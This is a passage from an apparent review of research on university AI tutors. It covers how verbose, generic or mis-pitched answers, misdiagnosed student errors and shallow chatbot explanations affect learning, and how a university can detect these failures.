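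The human tutors' messages averaged about 10 words, and the students' about seven. The study gives no word counts for the models, but it reports how many teaching actions (such as hints, questions, corrections or confirmations) each message contained. About 72% of the human messages contained a single action, and 3.6% contained three or more. By comparison, 43% of Gemini's messages and 32% of GPT-4o's contained a single action, while 82% of Llama's contained exactly two.

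The models and the human tutors gave broadly similar kinds of help, and hints made up about 45% of all actions for both. But questions made up 21.5% of the human tutors' actions and only about 7% of GPT-4o's and Gemini's, which corrected students more often instead. In this setting, the models' messages were more complex because they combined several kinds of feedback, not because they asked more questions. The question overload in EduWild may come more from lecturers' instructions, which often tell a bot to guide students by asking questions.

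Some of the gap may come from the method. The prompt listed five types of action and asked each model for its "actions", and the plural could have encouraged it to use more than one. The models also labelled their own messages, and nobody checked the labels. The human tutors were crowdworkers, not trained teachers, so their short messages are not necessarily a standard to copy. Kucheria and colleagues did not measure learning, and a correction followed by a hint may sometimes help more than either alone. A ten-word message is also better suited to correcting a missing Italian preposition than to explaining a proof or a p-value.

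## Why are answers too general or pitched at the wrong level, and what makes them fit?

A shorter reply may still not fit the student, since even a ten-word hint can be too vague to act on or contain a term the student has never met. A tutor needs information about the student to pitch an answer well, but short messages like those in EduWild rarely contain it. Tutors also often lack the course's own terms and marking criteria. Even when a student shows their work, the model may misjudge what is wrong with it.

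### What students leave out

For *Design and Evaluation Attributes for Scalable, Cost-Effective Personalization of LLM Tutors*, Rai, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran four focus groups at Georgia State University with 60 students from an introductory Python course. The students tried Khanmigo, a tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy that mostly guides students by asking questions, and CS50.ai, which Harvard built for its introductory computer science course and which answers more directly.

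A more precise question can get a fuller answer that still doesn't match the course. One student, who had to count the lowercase letters in a piece of text, asked CS50.ai "How do I start my loop?" and got an almost empty loop, with no explanation of how to use it for the task. Another student asked how to loop through each character in a string and got a full explanation. But both replies used the programming language C, and the course taught Python. Neither student had mentioned Python, and CS50.ai draws on the lectures of a Harvard course that teaches C first.

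Students also wanted different things from the same tutor. They complained that Khanmigo's debugging help was too general and slow, and that CS50.ai was wordy and assumed prior knowledge. The same researchers' summary for developers, *Co-Designing LLM Tutors for Student Success* (2025), links these complaints to students' experience. Confident programmers liked that CS50.ai named the error at once, but beginners could find this overwhelming or too technical. Khanmigo's step-by-step approach helped beginners but sometimes felt too broad or inefficient to experienced students. Some students also struggled when a tutor used concepts their class had not yet covered.

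This fits the expertise reversal effect, in which help that suits beginners can hold back more advanced students. However, the focus groups mainly recorded what students liked, which may not be what taught them most.

### Missing course terms and standards

An accurate reply can also use a different level of detail from the course. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' written proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. In 16 cases, students got stuck on feedback that was accurate but hard to understand. Often Lean required a justification for a small step that students thought they had already explained, and they could not connect this to the larger flaw in the proof. The system also marked some correct textbook facts as "unverified" because its small library did not include them, and students took this to mean the facts were wrong.

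Marking criteria cause similar trouble, because lecturers write them for people who attended the course. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes FeedbackWriter, a program the researchers built to draft comments on economics essays for teaching assistants at the University of Michigan. One criterion was "Perform a thorough welfare analysis". Teaching assistants knew from the lectures that this meant discussing the gains to consumers and producers and the deadweight loss (the value that an inefficient market wastes). A model might accept an essay that mentioned only the deadweight loss. The researchers therefore rewrote the criterion to require students to explain why the loss exists and why it is large in this case.

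### Misjudging the student's work

A tutor that can see a student's attempt still has to work out what is right and wrong in it. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, tested this ability in propositional logic, where students derive a conclusion from given statements by applying fixed rules one step at a time. A computer can list every valid proof step, so the researchers could check the tutor's judgements. They classed each step as optimal if it brought the proof closer to its conclusion, valid but suboptimal if it followed the rules without doing so, or wrong.

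Seven language models each played the student on 516 unfinished proofs from an undergraduate discrete mathematics course, proposing and justifying a next step for each proof. Each model then acted as the tutor, labelling its own step and writing two or three sentences of feedback. It did this once with only the correct next step to compare against, once with the full justification as well, and once with the full justification plus its own earlier feedback to review. This produced 10,836 pairs of steps and feedback.

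All seven models recognised optimal steps almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 94% to 99%. (F1 combines how many steps of a type a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label.) The scores were between 0% and 76% for valid but suboptimal steps, and between 4% and 55% for wrong ones. The models also erred in different directions:

| Model | Valid but suboptimal steps it called wrong | Wrong steps it called valid |
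|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| GPT-o3 | 41% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 55% | 28% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (fewer than 50 cases) | 91% | 6% |

Llama would often tell a student that sound but roundabout reasoning was wrong, while Gemini would confirm most of a student's mistakes. The choice of model explained more than 95% of the variation in scores, and how much of the correct solution the models were given explained less than 1%.

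A tutor that misdiagnoses an error can also give vague feedback. One proof began with a statement of the form "it is not true that the gate is shut and the bell is ringing". The simulated student concluded that the gate was open and the bell was ringing, which does not follow, because the gate could be open and the bell silent. The tutor replied "Great job applying double negation here!" and suggested thinking about how to use the result. When the model reviewed this reply with the full solution available, it first praised "a good attempt" and then moved on to the correct rule. Two human raters scored 100 replies from each condition and gave the lowest marks for identifying the specific error and for giving guidance the student could act on.

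These error rates may overstate what real students would encounter. Each model judged steps that it had proposed itself, so as the tutor it was likely to miss the same mistakes it had missed as the student. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much better at formal reasoning. On the other hand, every step in logic is either valid or not, and an essay can't be checked that way.

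Even a correct diagnosis of a student's misconception may not improve a tutor's reply. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested small language models as mathematics tutors for simulated students. Three LLM judges (language models that score other models' answers) rated the tutoring successful in 74.1% of cases when the tutor received the correct diagnosis, 74.0% when it received none, and 77.7% when it received a wrong one. Putting the diagnosis first and telling the tutor to address it made no reliable difference either. Small models may make little use of a diagnosis, or simulated students may recover so easily that generic help is enough.

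Hints can also fail to explain their purpose. In *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints*, Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) had a language model write hints for 1,050 points students had reached in logic proofs. The hints were 75% accurate, and human raters found them clear. They were weaker at explaining why the student was getting that hint and how it fitted into the proof, so a student could take the next step without seeing how it helped to complete the proof.

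### A software engineering course at Carnegie Mellon

A tutor's answers can be accurate but pitched at the wrong level, even when the lecturer has prepared the tutor carefully. *From Domain Understanding to Design Readiness* (Wlodarski, 2026) describes a tutor for 29 master's students at Carnegie Mellon University's Silicon Valley campus in autumn 2024. The students had two weeks to design an automated cryptocurrency trading system using domain-driven design, a method that organises software around the concepts and vocabulary of the business it serves. Most knew little about finance or the method.

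Wlodarski, who taught the course, set up a customised ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5 and could draw on the lecture slides, the project specification and a good solution by a student. Before each of three classes, the students entered two questions that Wlodarski had written and then took a short knowledge check. Wlodarski scored a random 60 of the 174 answers from 0 to 3 on five criteria. The averages, as a share of the maximum, were:

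| Criterion | Average score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.9% |
| Relevance | 92.2% |
| Pedagogical value (depth, structure and examples) | 89.4% |
| Cognitive load (a high score means clear, concise and at the right level) | 82.8% |
| Support and encouragement | 37.8% |

Two answers had minor inaccuracies, and none had serious errors. Four answers (about 7%) were very verbose, and in one case the student asked the tutor to rephrase. One answer was clearly too general. It answered a question about the typical components of a trading system with a list of labels and little explanation.

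Even so, some students called the explanations "too technical" and others "too simplified". Some who already understood a topic found the answers "too general". All the students had entered identical questions, and the tutor had no information about who was asking. Eight of the 29 had invested, worked in financial technology or studied finance, so one level of detail was unlikely to suit everyone.

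The tutor earned these scores under favourable conditions. Wlodarski based the questions on earlier students' misconceptions and refined the tutor until it gave consistently acceptable answers in five trial runs. The 60 answers respond to only six questions, and the analysis left out the students' own follow-ups, which would have been less carefully worded.

The rating also depends heavily on one person. Two teaching assistants rescored 15 of the conversations and matched Wlodarski's scores exactly 72% to 74% of the time, with almost all other scores one point apart. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the accuracy and verbosity figures are a poor guide to current tutors. The depth problem is more likely to persist, because a better model still has no information about a student who enters a standard question.

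Wlodarski drew 17 teaching practices from the course. To control how detailed answers are, lecturers should state in the system prompt how much depth they want, for instance three or four sentences with one concrete example, and then check the result on sample questions. They should also run each question several times and put the best one to three answers in the prompt as examples.

Wlodarski recommends giving the tutor a list of banned terms and requiring it to define any term from outside the course materials. The Carnegie Mellon prompt banned advanced design terms such as "aggregate", and Wlodarski had to repeat the ban for it to work. The prompt did not ban advanced finance terms, and some appeared in answers.

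Most of this advice is untested. Wlodarski describes the practices on depth and sample answers as reflections on what went wrong, and did not compare a tutor that followed them with one that did not.

### Complaints about feedback on writing

When a tutor gives feedback on writing, it has plenty of the student's own work to go on. *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (Liu, Simion and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mainly at the University of Toronto Mississauga, compared comments on technical writing from GPT-4, Llama 3.1 8B (a model small enough to run on a laptop) and course staff. Both models received the marking criteria and retrieved course material. Students saw all three sets of comments on their own work without being told the source of each.

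| Course | Students | Preferred Llama | Preferred GPT-4 | Preferred staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory programming | 176 | 54.5% | 30.1% | 15.3% |
| Operating systems (third year) | 80 | 61.3% | 15.0% | 23.8% |
| Writing about AI (third year) | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Students liked the clear structure of the AI comments but also called them verbose and generic. One complained that they lacked "actual examples on how to improve". Another student, writing about generative AI, received advice to cite sources from the early 2010s, when hardly any on the topic existed.

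How the AI's feedback compared with that of staff depended partly on how much time staff had. In the introductory course, markers on tight deadlines wrote short summaries, which students found the most readable but lacking in detail. In the writing course, the AI's comments looked generic next to those of the instructor, who spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 reports and referred to particular quotations and pages.

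Students' experience also seemed to matter. First-year programmers often took long comments to be helpful, while Liu, Simion and colleagues suggest that third-year students were quicker to notice superficial advice. Both models were probably verbose partly because they were instructed to give feedback, reasoning and suggestions on every criterion.

A longer study, *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026), tested whether better instructions make feedback less generic. It followed 283 first-year humanities students in an Estonian university course in autumn 2025. For each of 13 assignments, students wrote a short reflective essay, gave it to a chatbot of their choice with a shared course prompt, and wrote a sentence or two on whether the feedback was useful. Of 2,988 such comments, 57% called the feedback helpful, 34% were mixed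 and 9% called it unhelpful.

After the fourth assignment, the course changed the prompt to ask for more concrete feedback tied to the essay. The share of feedback in the most specific category rose from 2% to 11%. Students complained less that the more specific feedback was generic or repetitive, but specificity alone did not make them find it useful. The share of responses that mentioned usable suggestions fell from 67% on the first assignment to 43% on the last. Complaints that the chatbot had misread the essay or the task peaked at 19% on the twelfth assignment.

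Karjus and colleagues cannot say why, because the prompt changed for everyone at once and students may have tired of the task. They also estimate, using detection software, that AI wrote 8.5% of the first essays and 40.3% of the last, and specific comments are of little use to a student who did not write the essay.

### Asking for the student's attempt first

The simplest way to find out where a student is stuck is to ask for their attempt. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes GPTutor, a system for undergraduate discrete mathematics that combines a chatbot with a proof-review tool. Students submit their own written proofs to the review tool and get comments on particular parts, so every reply can refer to the student's attempt.

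Students may need a prompt to do this extra work. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of giving AI feedback to 13,037 University of Queensland students on resources they had written. Students who only received comments had an estimated 14.1% chance of taking them up. When a chat about the feedback was optional, the figure was 0.1%. It was 26.2% when the software prompted students to select suggestions, judge whether they were relevant and then discuss them. The groups came from successive cohorts, so other changes could explain part of the gap, and greater uptake does not prove greater learning.

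None of these studies compares a tutor that asks for an attempt with an otherwise identical tutor that does not. Seeing a student's attempt may also not be enough, since the models in Yasir and colleagues' study saw the student's step and reasoning every time and still misjudged many of them.

### Grounding and sample answers

Grounding a tutor in course material can give it the right vocabulary and content. The University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon tutors were both grounded this way. Wlodarski believes the materials helped keep answers accurate, and found that relevance dipped where the files covered too little finance, but there was no ungrounded tutor for comparison. Students called the Toronto comments generic even though they were grounded too. Material from the wrong course can even make an answer fit worse, as happened with the C code from CS50.ai.

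Detailed marking criteria are more promising because they state what a good answer must contain. Teaching assistants using FeedbackWriter corrected an average of 4.7 AI judgements per first draft on one essay assignment and 0.7 on the next assignment. Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement to clearer criteria, but the two assignments also had different topics, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference.

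Sample answers have the least evidence behind them. FeedbackWriter's prompt included three sample questions from instructors, but the researchers did not test the effect of including them. Yasir and colleagues tried adding examples while preparing their prompts and saw no significant difference in performance. A sample answer can show a model how long and technical a reply should be, but not what the current student has misunderstood.

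### Having a person review the feedback

FeedbackWriter is the only one of these remedies that has been tested in a randomised trial. For each marking criterion, the program finds the relevant sentences in an essay, assesses whether the student has met it and drafts a comment. A teaching assistant can use, edit or ignore the draft, and students see only what the assistant inserts.

The trial involved 354 students, 11 teaching assistants and two essay assignments in early 2025. For the first essay, assistants in randomly chosen sections used the AI drafts, and the other assistants worked from the same criteria and a collection of past comments. The groups swapped for the second essay.

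Students whose assistants used the AI drafts wrote better revisions, by about 5 percentage points (d = 0.50). The assistants' comments were also more specific. One student who had written about insulin was asked "What would happen if insulin were priced at its marginal cost?", while a comparable comment written without AI referred to the solutions discussed in class. With the drafts, about 89% of the comments on problems gave the student something to act on, compared with 76% without AI.

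However, students did no better on a later test of the same concepts, and the assistants saved no time. The assistants also wrote more feedback, averaging 286 words per essay instead of 157. GPT-4o scored the revisions using the same procedure that had produced the drafts, so the scores may favour students who followed its comments. A human expert agreed with 84.6% of GPT-4o's judgements in a sample of 60 essays.

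The trial compared assistants with and without AI, so it does not show how much worse unreviewed AI comments would have been. The assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgements and edited 806 comments after inserting them, which gives some idea. Many edits were to comments on answers that nearly met the criterion, where a general question could leave a student thinking they had already met it. For example, one student called two kinds of milk "substitutes" when the criterion required "substitutes in consumption", so an assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?"

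Assistants also cut explanations that they thought students would skip, and replaced several detailed comments with one when a student had missed a whole concept. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) also recommends that AI feedback be concise and identify the most fundamental problem instead of listing every error. Review by assistants works for essays, where comments can take a few days, but not for a chat, where students expect a reply within seconds.

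### A generic reply made specific

Suppose the first-year statistics student has now studied hypothesis testing and submits this conclusion: "p = 0.03, so there is a 97% chance that the new teaching method works." A generic reply might be: "Good work on calculating the p-value! Remember to interpret it carefully and link your conclusion to the context of the study." The reply isn't wrong, but it would suit almost any submission, and the student cannot tell what to change.

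A more specific version would read, "Your p-value of 0.03 is right, but it does not mean there is a 97% chance that the method works. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the method makes no difference. Can you rewrite your conclusion using the sentence for reporting results in Lecture 5 that begins 'If there were no difference, ...'?"

To write the specific reply, the tutor needs the student's conclusion, a correct diagnosis of the mistake and the lecture notes. A sample answer could help it set the length and level of language. The specific reply is about two and a half times as long as the generic one, but each sentence helps the student correct the mistake. It is also riskier. If the tutor mistook a correct conclusion for an error, the specific reply could lead the student to replace a right answer with a wrong one, while the generic reply would probably do little harm.

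## Do long or shallow answers leave students understanding less?

The specific reply to the student who misread p = 0.03 was longer than the generic one and still better, but a long reply might make it harder for a confused student to find the part that matters. One large study of real conversations suggests this, but it only observed students, so it cannot show that long replies caused the confusion. The most relevant experiments changed other things along with length. Researchers have run more experiments on shallow answers, with mixed results, but most compare a chatbot with a web search, not two kinds of chatbot reply.

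### What confused students wrote next

In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) at the University of Delaware analysed real conversations from StudyChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The logs come from an undergraduate AI course in autumn 2024 and spring 2025, in which students could get help with seven assignments from a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o mini. They contain 16,851 exchanges, each with one student message and one reply, from 203 students.

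The researchers studied what they call confusion windows, each made up of two consecutive exchanges. A window opens when a student's message repeats the question, rephrases the same confusion or makes the same error again, which shows that the previous reply did not help. The researchers measured the chatbot's reply to that message and used the student's next message as the outcome.

Suppose a student asks why a loop never ends, gets a reply, and asks the same thing in other words. The repeated question opens the window, and the researchers measured the reply to it. The window counts as understanding if the student then writes "I see", and as renewed confusion if the student asks again why the loop won't stop. A student's first question never opens a window, so the study covers only students who were still stuck after at least one reply.

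Students showed this kind of confusion in 1,912 messages. The conversation ended there in 194 cases and continued in the other 1,718, which came from 152 students. When it continued, students showed renewed confusion in 25.8% of cases, showed understanding in 11.7%, and carried on with the same topic without clearly showing either in 62.5%.

A language model, Gemma 4, labelled the messages and replies. To check its labels, two people independently labelled 150 pairs of exchanges. They agreed closely with the model on confusion and understanding (kappa of 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and somewhat less on whether a reply contained a concrete example, comparison or analogy (0.79).

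The table shows how three features of a reply were related to the student's next message. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how precise each estimate is.

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio for understanding | Odds ratio for renewed confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional 100 words | 0.80 (0.72–0.89) | 1.10 (1.03–1.19) |
| A concrete example, comparison or analogy | 2.08 (1.23–3.51) | 0.52 (0.27–1.00) |
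| Encouragement or sympathy | 1.03 (0.63–1.67) | 1.16 (0.81–1.68) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no link. Longer replies were linked to less understanding and more renewed confusion, while concrete examples were linked to more understanding. Encouragement made no detectable difference. The researchers estimated all three together, so the odds ratio for length compares replies with the same use of examples and encouragement.

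### How large the differences are

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Understanding followed in 11.7% of windows, so the odds were 0.117 / 0.883, or about 0.1325. An odds ratio of 0.80 means that each extra 100 words multiplies these odds by 0.80. For a reply 200 words shorter, the calculation runs the other way, dividing by 0.80 twice:

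new odds = 0.1325 / (0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 0.207

new probability = 0.207 / (1 + 0.207) ≈ 17%

If the link were causal, cutting 200 words would raise the rate of understanding from about 12% to about 17%. Using the two ends of the confidence interval instead of 0.80 gives a range of 14% to 20%. By the same calculation, renewed confusion would fall from about 26% to 22%. These changes are moderate for a cut that would remove nearly half of the median reply's 439 words.

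The raw figures show the same pattern. Students showed understanding after 16.2% of replies in the shortest quarter and 6.1% of those in the longest, and renewed confusion after 20.8% and 30.1%, respectively. After replies with a concrete example, 21.1% of students showed understanding, compared with 11.2% after replies without one.

### Why shorter replies might not help

Question difficulty is the most obvious alternative explanation. Hard questions tend to draw long replies, and students who ask them are less likely to understand whatever the chatbot writes. Sharmin and colleagues note that their model does not account for how serious the original confusion was. Chatbots also tend to write more when they are uncertain, so some of the long replies may have failed because they were wrong. In either case, shortening the reply would not help the student.

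The measure of understanding is also loose. It includes cases where students moved on to a new topic without showing confusion, on the assumption that people usually change the subject once a problem is settled. But students may also change the subject after giving up, or after pasting in code that works but that they can't explain. The analysis leaves out the 194 messages from confused students that ended a conversation, although some of those students may have given up and others may have found their answer. No student took a test, so the study measures how conversations went rather than what students learned.

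The result for concrete examples rests on only 90 of the 1,718 replies, and understanding followed just 19 of those. The link between examples and renewed confusion narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). The chatbot may also have offered examples more often when the question was easy to illustrate.

It is also unclear how far the finding extends to shorter replies. The median chatbot message in EduWild had 141 words, and very few of the StudyChat replies were that short. A 600-word reply may well be worse than a 300-word one for a student who is stuck, but the data provide little evidence on whether cutting a 140-word reply to 70 words would help.

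### Two experiments on explanations

Randomly assigning explanations to participants avoids the problem of difficulty. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations from language models could teach people a strategy for finding faults. Participants saw an electrical circuit with exactly one faulty part and chose which point to test first. The best test rules out about half of the possible locations whatever its result. Participants scored 1 for the most informative test available, 0 for a test that gave no information, and between 0 and 1 for any other test.

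The researchers recruited 150 adults online and analysed data from 144. During three training phases, 40 people received only visual feedback on their answers, 62 also received explanations written by language models, and 42 received short explanations by experts instead. Everyone then answered 15 questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, all of which require the same strategy.

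The expert explanation for the last training phase is a 38-word instruction to choose the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. The model's explanation is about 320 words long. It describes four named strategies, including a "Group Size Calculator", and how to apply each one, then repeats the benefits of an even split.

Three LLM judges, two of which had also written explanations for the study, had rated such model-written explanations highly, and above texts that had taught people a game and a sorting method in earlier experiments. Yet in the tests the researchers planned in advance, the three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of question. On average, neither type of explanation beat practice with feedback.

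The researchers found a difference only when they divided people by their score on the first question. Among the 56 who scored higher, those given expert explanations did better on the circuit questions, by about one standard deviation, than those who only practised (d = 1.08) and those given the model's explanations (d = 0.97). The model's explanations gave these higher scorers no detectable advantage over practice alone. Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation stops helping when understanding it takes more effort than solving the problem unaided.

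That is a plausible account of why a long reply might fail, but this evidence for it is weak. Each group had fewer than 20 stronger starters on average, and the researchers had not planned the comparison. Participants also seem to have answered the question used to sort them into stronger and weaker only after the training, so the explanations may have affected who counted as strong. The expert and model texts differed in structure, vocabulary and authorship as well as in length. The experiment provides better evidence that a high rating from an LLM judge does not guarantee that an explanation will teach people anything.

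In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of explanatory text roughly equal and varied what it covered. The 971 first-year engineering students each read two short programs, at least one of which used recursion, where a function calls itself. Each program came with three explanations by GPT-4o. Some students got three nearly identical general summaries from the same prompt. Others got one explanation of what the code did, one of the concept behind it and one of its goal.

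Students given varied explanations answered more of the open questions correctly than students given general summaries, by about eight percentage points on each of the three programs in the study. For the program that summed a list of numbers, 47.9% of those with varied explanations were right, compared with 40.2% of those with general summaries. However, the overall difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.095). Multiple-choice scores hardly differed, partly because nearly everyone did well.

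The students with three near-identical summaries did not feel more burdened than the others. When asked whether they had received too little or too much information, all groups averaged 3.3 to 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Given the redundancy effect, one would expect a higher rating for repeated text, but a single survey question is a crude measure of cognitive load, and roughly a fifth of students said they had not needed or not read the explanations. If the eight-point gap is real, it suggests that what an explanation of a given length covers matters to beginners, even when the length seems fine.

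### No experiment on length alone

No published experiment appears to have varied only the length of a tutor's replies and measured what students understood. Sharmin and colleagues call for one that varies length and concrete examples separately and tests comprehension directly. It would need at least four versions of a reply, short and long, each with and without an example, and would randomly assign one to each confused student.

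Such an experiment is hard to design because it is difficult to lengthen an explanation without changing its content. Researchers could add padding, such as restatements and general remarks, to test verbosity, or add correct but unrequested material, as in the 600-word reply about p-values, to test cognitive overload. The two could have different effects. A student may be able to skim past padding but feel obliged to understand the new ideas in a paragraph about statistical power. An experiment that mixed the two could show that long replies are worse, but not what to cut.

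Long answers can also do harm simply because students stop reading them. Sharmin and colleagues describe earlier research in which adding praise and emojis to feedback improved how students felt but may have made them less likely to read the whole message. If that is common, the position of the key sentence may matter as much as the word count.

### Less effort and weaker reasoning

An answer can also be easy to take in and still teach little. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, an early experiment on this, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) randomly assigned 91 students at a German university to use either ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, or Google to research whether a friend should worry about tiny mineral particles in sunscreen. After 20 minutes, the students wrote a recommendation with reasons, without access to notes, web pages or the chat.

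The ChatGPT group reported lower cognitive load on all three scales, each running from 1 to 7. The material seemed less complex to them (3.16, against 4.43 for the Google group) and the important information easier to find (3.00 against 3.96). The widest gap was in germane load, the effort of making sense of material and connecting it to what one already knows (3.14 against 4.79). But the ChatGPT group gave weaker reasons. They mentioned an average of 1.20 out of seven relevant points, such as the risk of inhaling the particles from a spray, compared with 1.87 for the Google group.

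This complicates the advice to reduce load. A clear, direct answer is less likely to overwhelm students, but they may remember little if it also removes the work of comparing and connecting ideas. In an exploratory follow-up analysis, the difference in germane load accounted for slightly under half of the difference in reasons, and the rest was not statistically significant.

The study assigned students to ChatGPT or Google at random, so the tools caused the difference between the groups. But it cannot isolate the effect of answer length, because the tools also differed in how many sources and views students saw and how much sorting they had to do. Students also had to spend the full 20 minutes on the task, even if the chatbot had answered everything in five.

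Newer experiments with better models give less uniform results. In the largest set, Shiri Melumad of the University of Pennsylvania and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 people, as *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* summarises. People who learned about a topic from a chatbot's summary tended to end up with shallower knowledge than those who used a web search. The proposed reason is that a ready-made summary spares people the work of finding and combining sources. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, written for a general audience, Melumad described the chatbot's appeal as a sense of "effortless learning" that may have a downside.

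In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had participants spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google. The Google group had to switch off the AI summaries that appear above search results. On a final test, the ChatGPT group did worse on average, especially when they had to apply or evaluate what they had learned.

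Participants' diaries offer a possible explanation. ChatGPT tended to give finished solutions more readily than the principles behind them, and its users explored less of the topic. They also felt less in control of their learning, which the researchers report added to the effort of managing it. In Stadler and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the chatbot seemed to make everything easier. The results may differ because researching a single question makes different demands from a week of self-directed study.

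*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these experiments, found no significant difference in new arguments or critical reasoning between people who used a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini and people who used a search engine. The 194 participants used one of the two to research a debated question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Before and after, they listed arguments for and against and explained their own position. The researchers had predicted that chatbot users would do worse on both measures. Most adults already know the standard arguments about school uniforms, so there may have been little left to learn. A study of this size could also miss a modest effect.

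In the medical education study *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet*, groups of students in 13 courses answered questions using one assigned source. Groups with ChatGPT came closest to the model answers, scoring 107 points, compared with 100 for videos, 97 for Google and 60 for scientific papers. The groups had their source in front of them, so these scores don't show how much students remembered later. Evidence about lasting learning is also scarce in research on tutors more generally, according to the review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026).

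These experiments compared general chatbots with search engines, and most participants were not studying for a course. Their results apply to a university tutor mainly when it gives complete, polished answers, as a general chatbot does. A tutor that asks students to work something out themselves might avoid the problem, but none of these experiments tested one.

### When students feel they have understood

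A shallow answer does more damage if the student does not notice that it is shallow. Learners who have just received an explanation can believe they understand it better than they do, which education researchers call an illusion of understanding. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a study of explainer videos, notes that even good explanations carry this risk. People may mistake the ease of following a clear explanation for the ability to reproduce or use it.

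Students' ratings of a tutor can therefore mislead. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that features which please students, such as smooth conversation and immediate answers, may lead them to put in less of the effort that learning requires. It cites a 1999 experiment by Kruger and Dunning in which the weakest quarter of students placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. If the same holds for students who use AI tutors, those who most need a fuller explanation may be the least likely to ask for one. However, the argument draws on older psychology and does not by itself show that tutors make students overconfident.

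There is some direct evidence that perceived and actual learning can differ. In an online experiment on correcting errors, *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), participants rated explanations as more effective than seeing only the correct answer, but the explanations did not reliably improve their learning, so a survey that asked only whether the explanations helped would have favoured them.

The accuracy people gain with a chatbot's help does not always last after the help ends, though. *Althea* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether claims were true. Some used one of two chatbots, some searched for themselves and others were in a control group. In the first round, the chatbot users were the most accurate, at about 85%, compared with 73% for those who searched and 58% for the control group. They were also more confident than the control group. In a later round,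 the chatbot users' accuracy fell to about 58%, while those who had searched reached 77%.

As the chatbot users became less accurate, their confidence also fell, to about the control group's level, so they were not left overconfident. The danger for a student comes earlier, at the end of a session that went well, when they decide whether they have studied enough. Fact-checking differs from learning a concept, so the figures show only that success with a chatbot's help can be a poor guide to later success.

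Overload may also increase this kind of dependence. Guo and Dong (2026) surveyed 600 undergraduates for *University students' overreliance on generative AI feedback in the learning process*. Students who reported higher cognitive load also reported handing more of their thinking to AI and relying too much on its feedback. The direct link between load and overreliance was stronger among students who were less in the habit of checking their own understanding. A one-time questionnaire cannot establish which came first. Difficult work may push students towards AI, or students who rely on AI may find their work harder because they have practised less.

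The illusion of understanding also bears on the StudyChat results, where a message such as "got it" counts as understanding. A student can write that after a reply that was merely easy to read. The student who accepted the vague definition of a p-value, for example, would probably have been counted as understanding it. If short replies are more likely to produce this false confidence, it explains some of their apparent advantage.

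## How can a university find out that its tutor is failing in these ways?

Many of these failures leave little trace. A student may write "got it" after an answer that was too vague to use, or give up on a long reply without saying so. Every detection method misses some failures, so a course team will usually need more than one.

### Expert rating with a rubric

In Wlodarski's rubric for the Carnegie Mellon tutor, an answer got 1 out of 3 for cognitive load if it was hard to follow because of poor structure, verbosity, ambiguous phrasing or sheer quantity. It got 1 for pedagogical value if it was superficial and left out details or examples. Scoring these separately distinguishes answers that are too general from those that overwhelm. But a lecturer can't tell from a low cognitive-load score whether to cut text or explain terms, so a course team would do better to score verbosity, overload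 and assumed knowledge separately.

Raters need practice to use such a rubric consistently. The two teaching assistants who checked Wlodarski's scores first trained for 90 minutes on five conversations. Their weighted kappas with Wlodarski, which count near misses as partial agreement, were 0.76 and 0.78. The team should count low scores as well as average them, because a few answers may have overwhelmed students even when the average for cognitive load is 83%.

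Experts can catch failures that students never mention, such as a missing step. They are less likely to notice when a term they know well is new to a first-year student. They also have time to read only a small sample, and they judge what the tutor wrote rather than what the student did with it.

### Student surveys, and why ratings differ from learning

A survey can reach every student, and well-chosen answer options make it more informative. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied AI feedback in an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, with about 1,000 students a semester, in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*. Students who received feedback on a failed submission could call it helpful, "not helpful but made sense", unhelpful and confusing, or misleading. Feedback that made sense but didn't help may have been too general, while confusing feedback may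 have been too advanced, and a star rating would not separate the two. But students rated the feedback on only about 38% of the sampled submissions, and those who skipped a long comment may also have skipped the rating.

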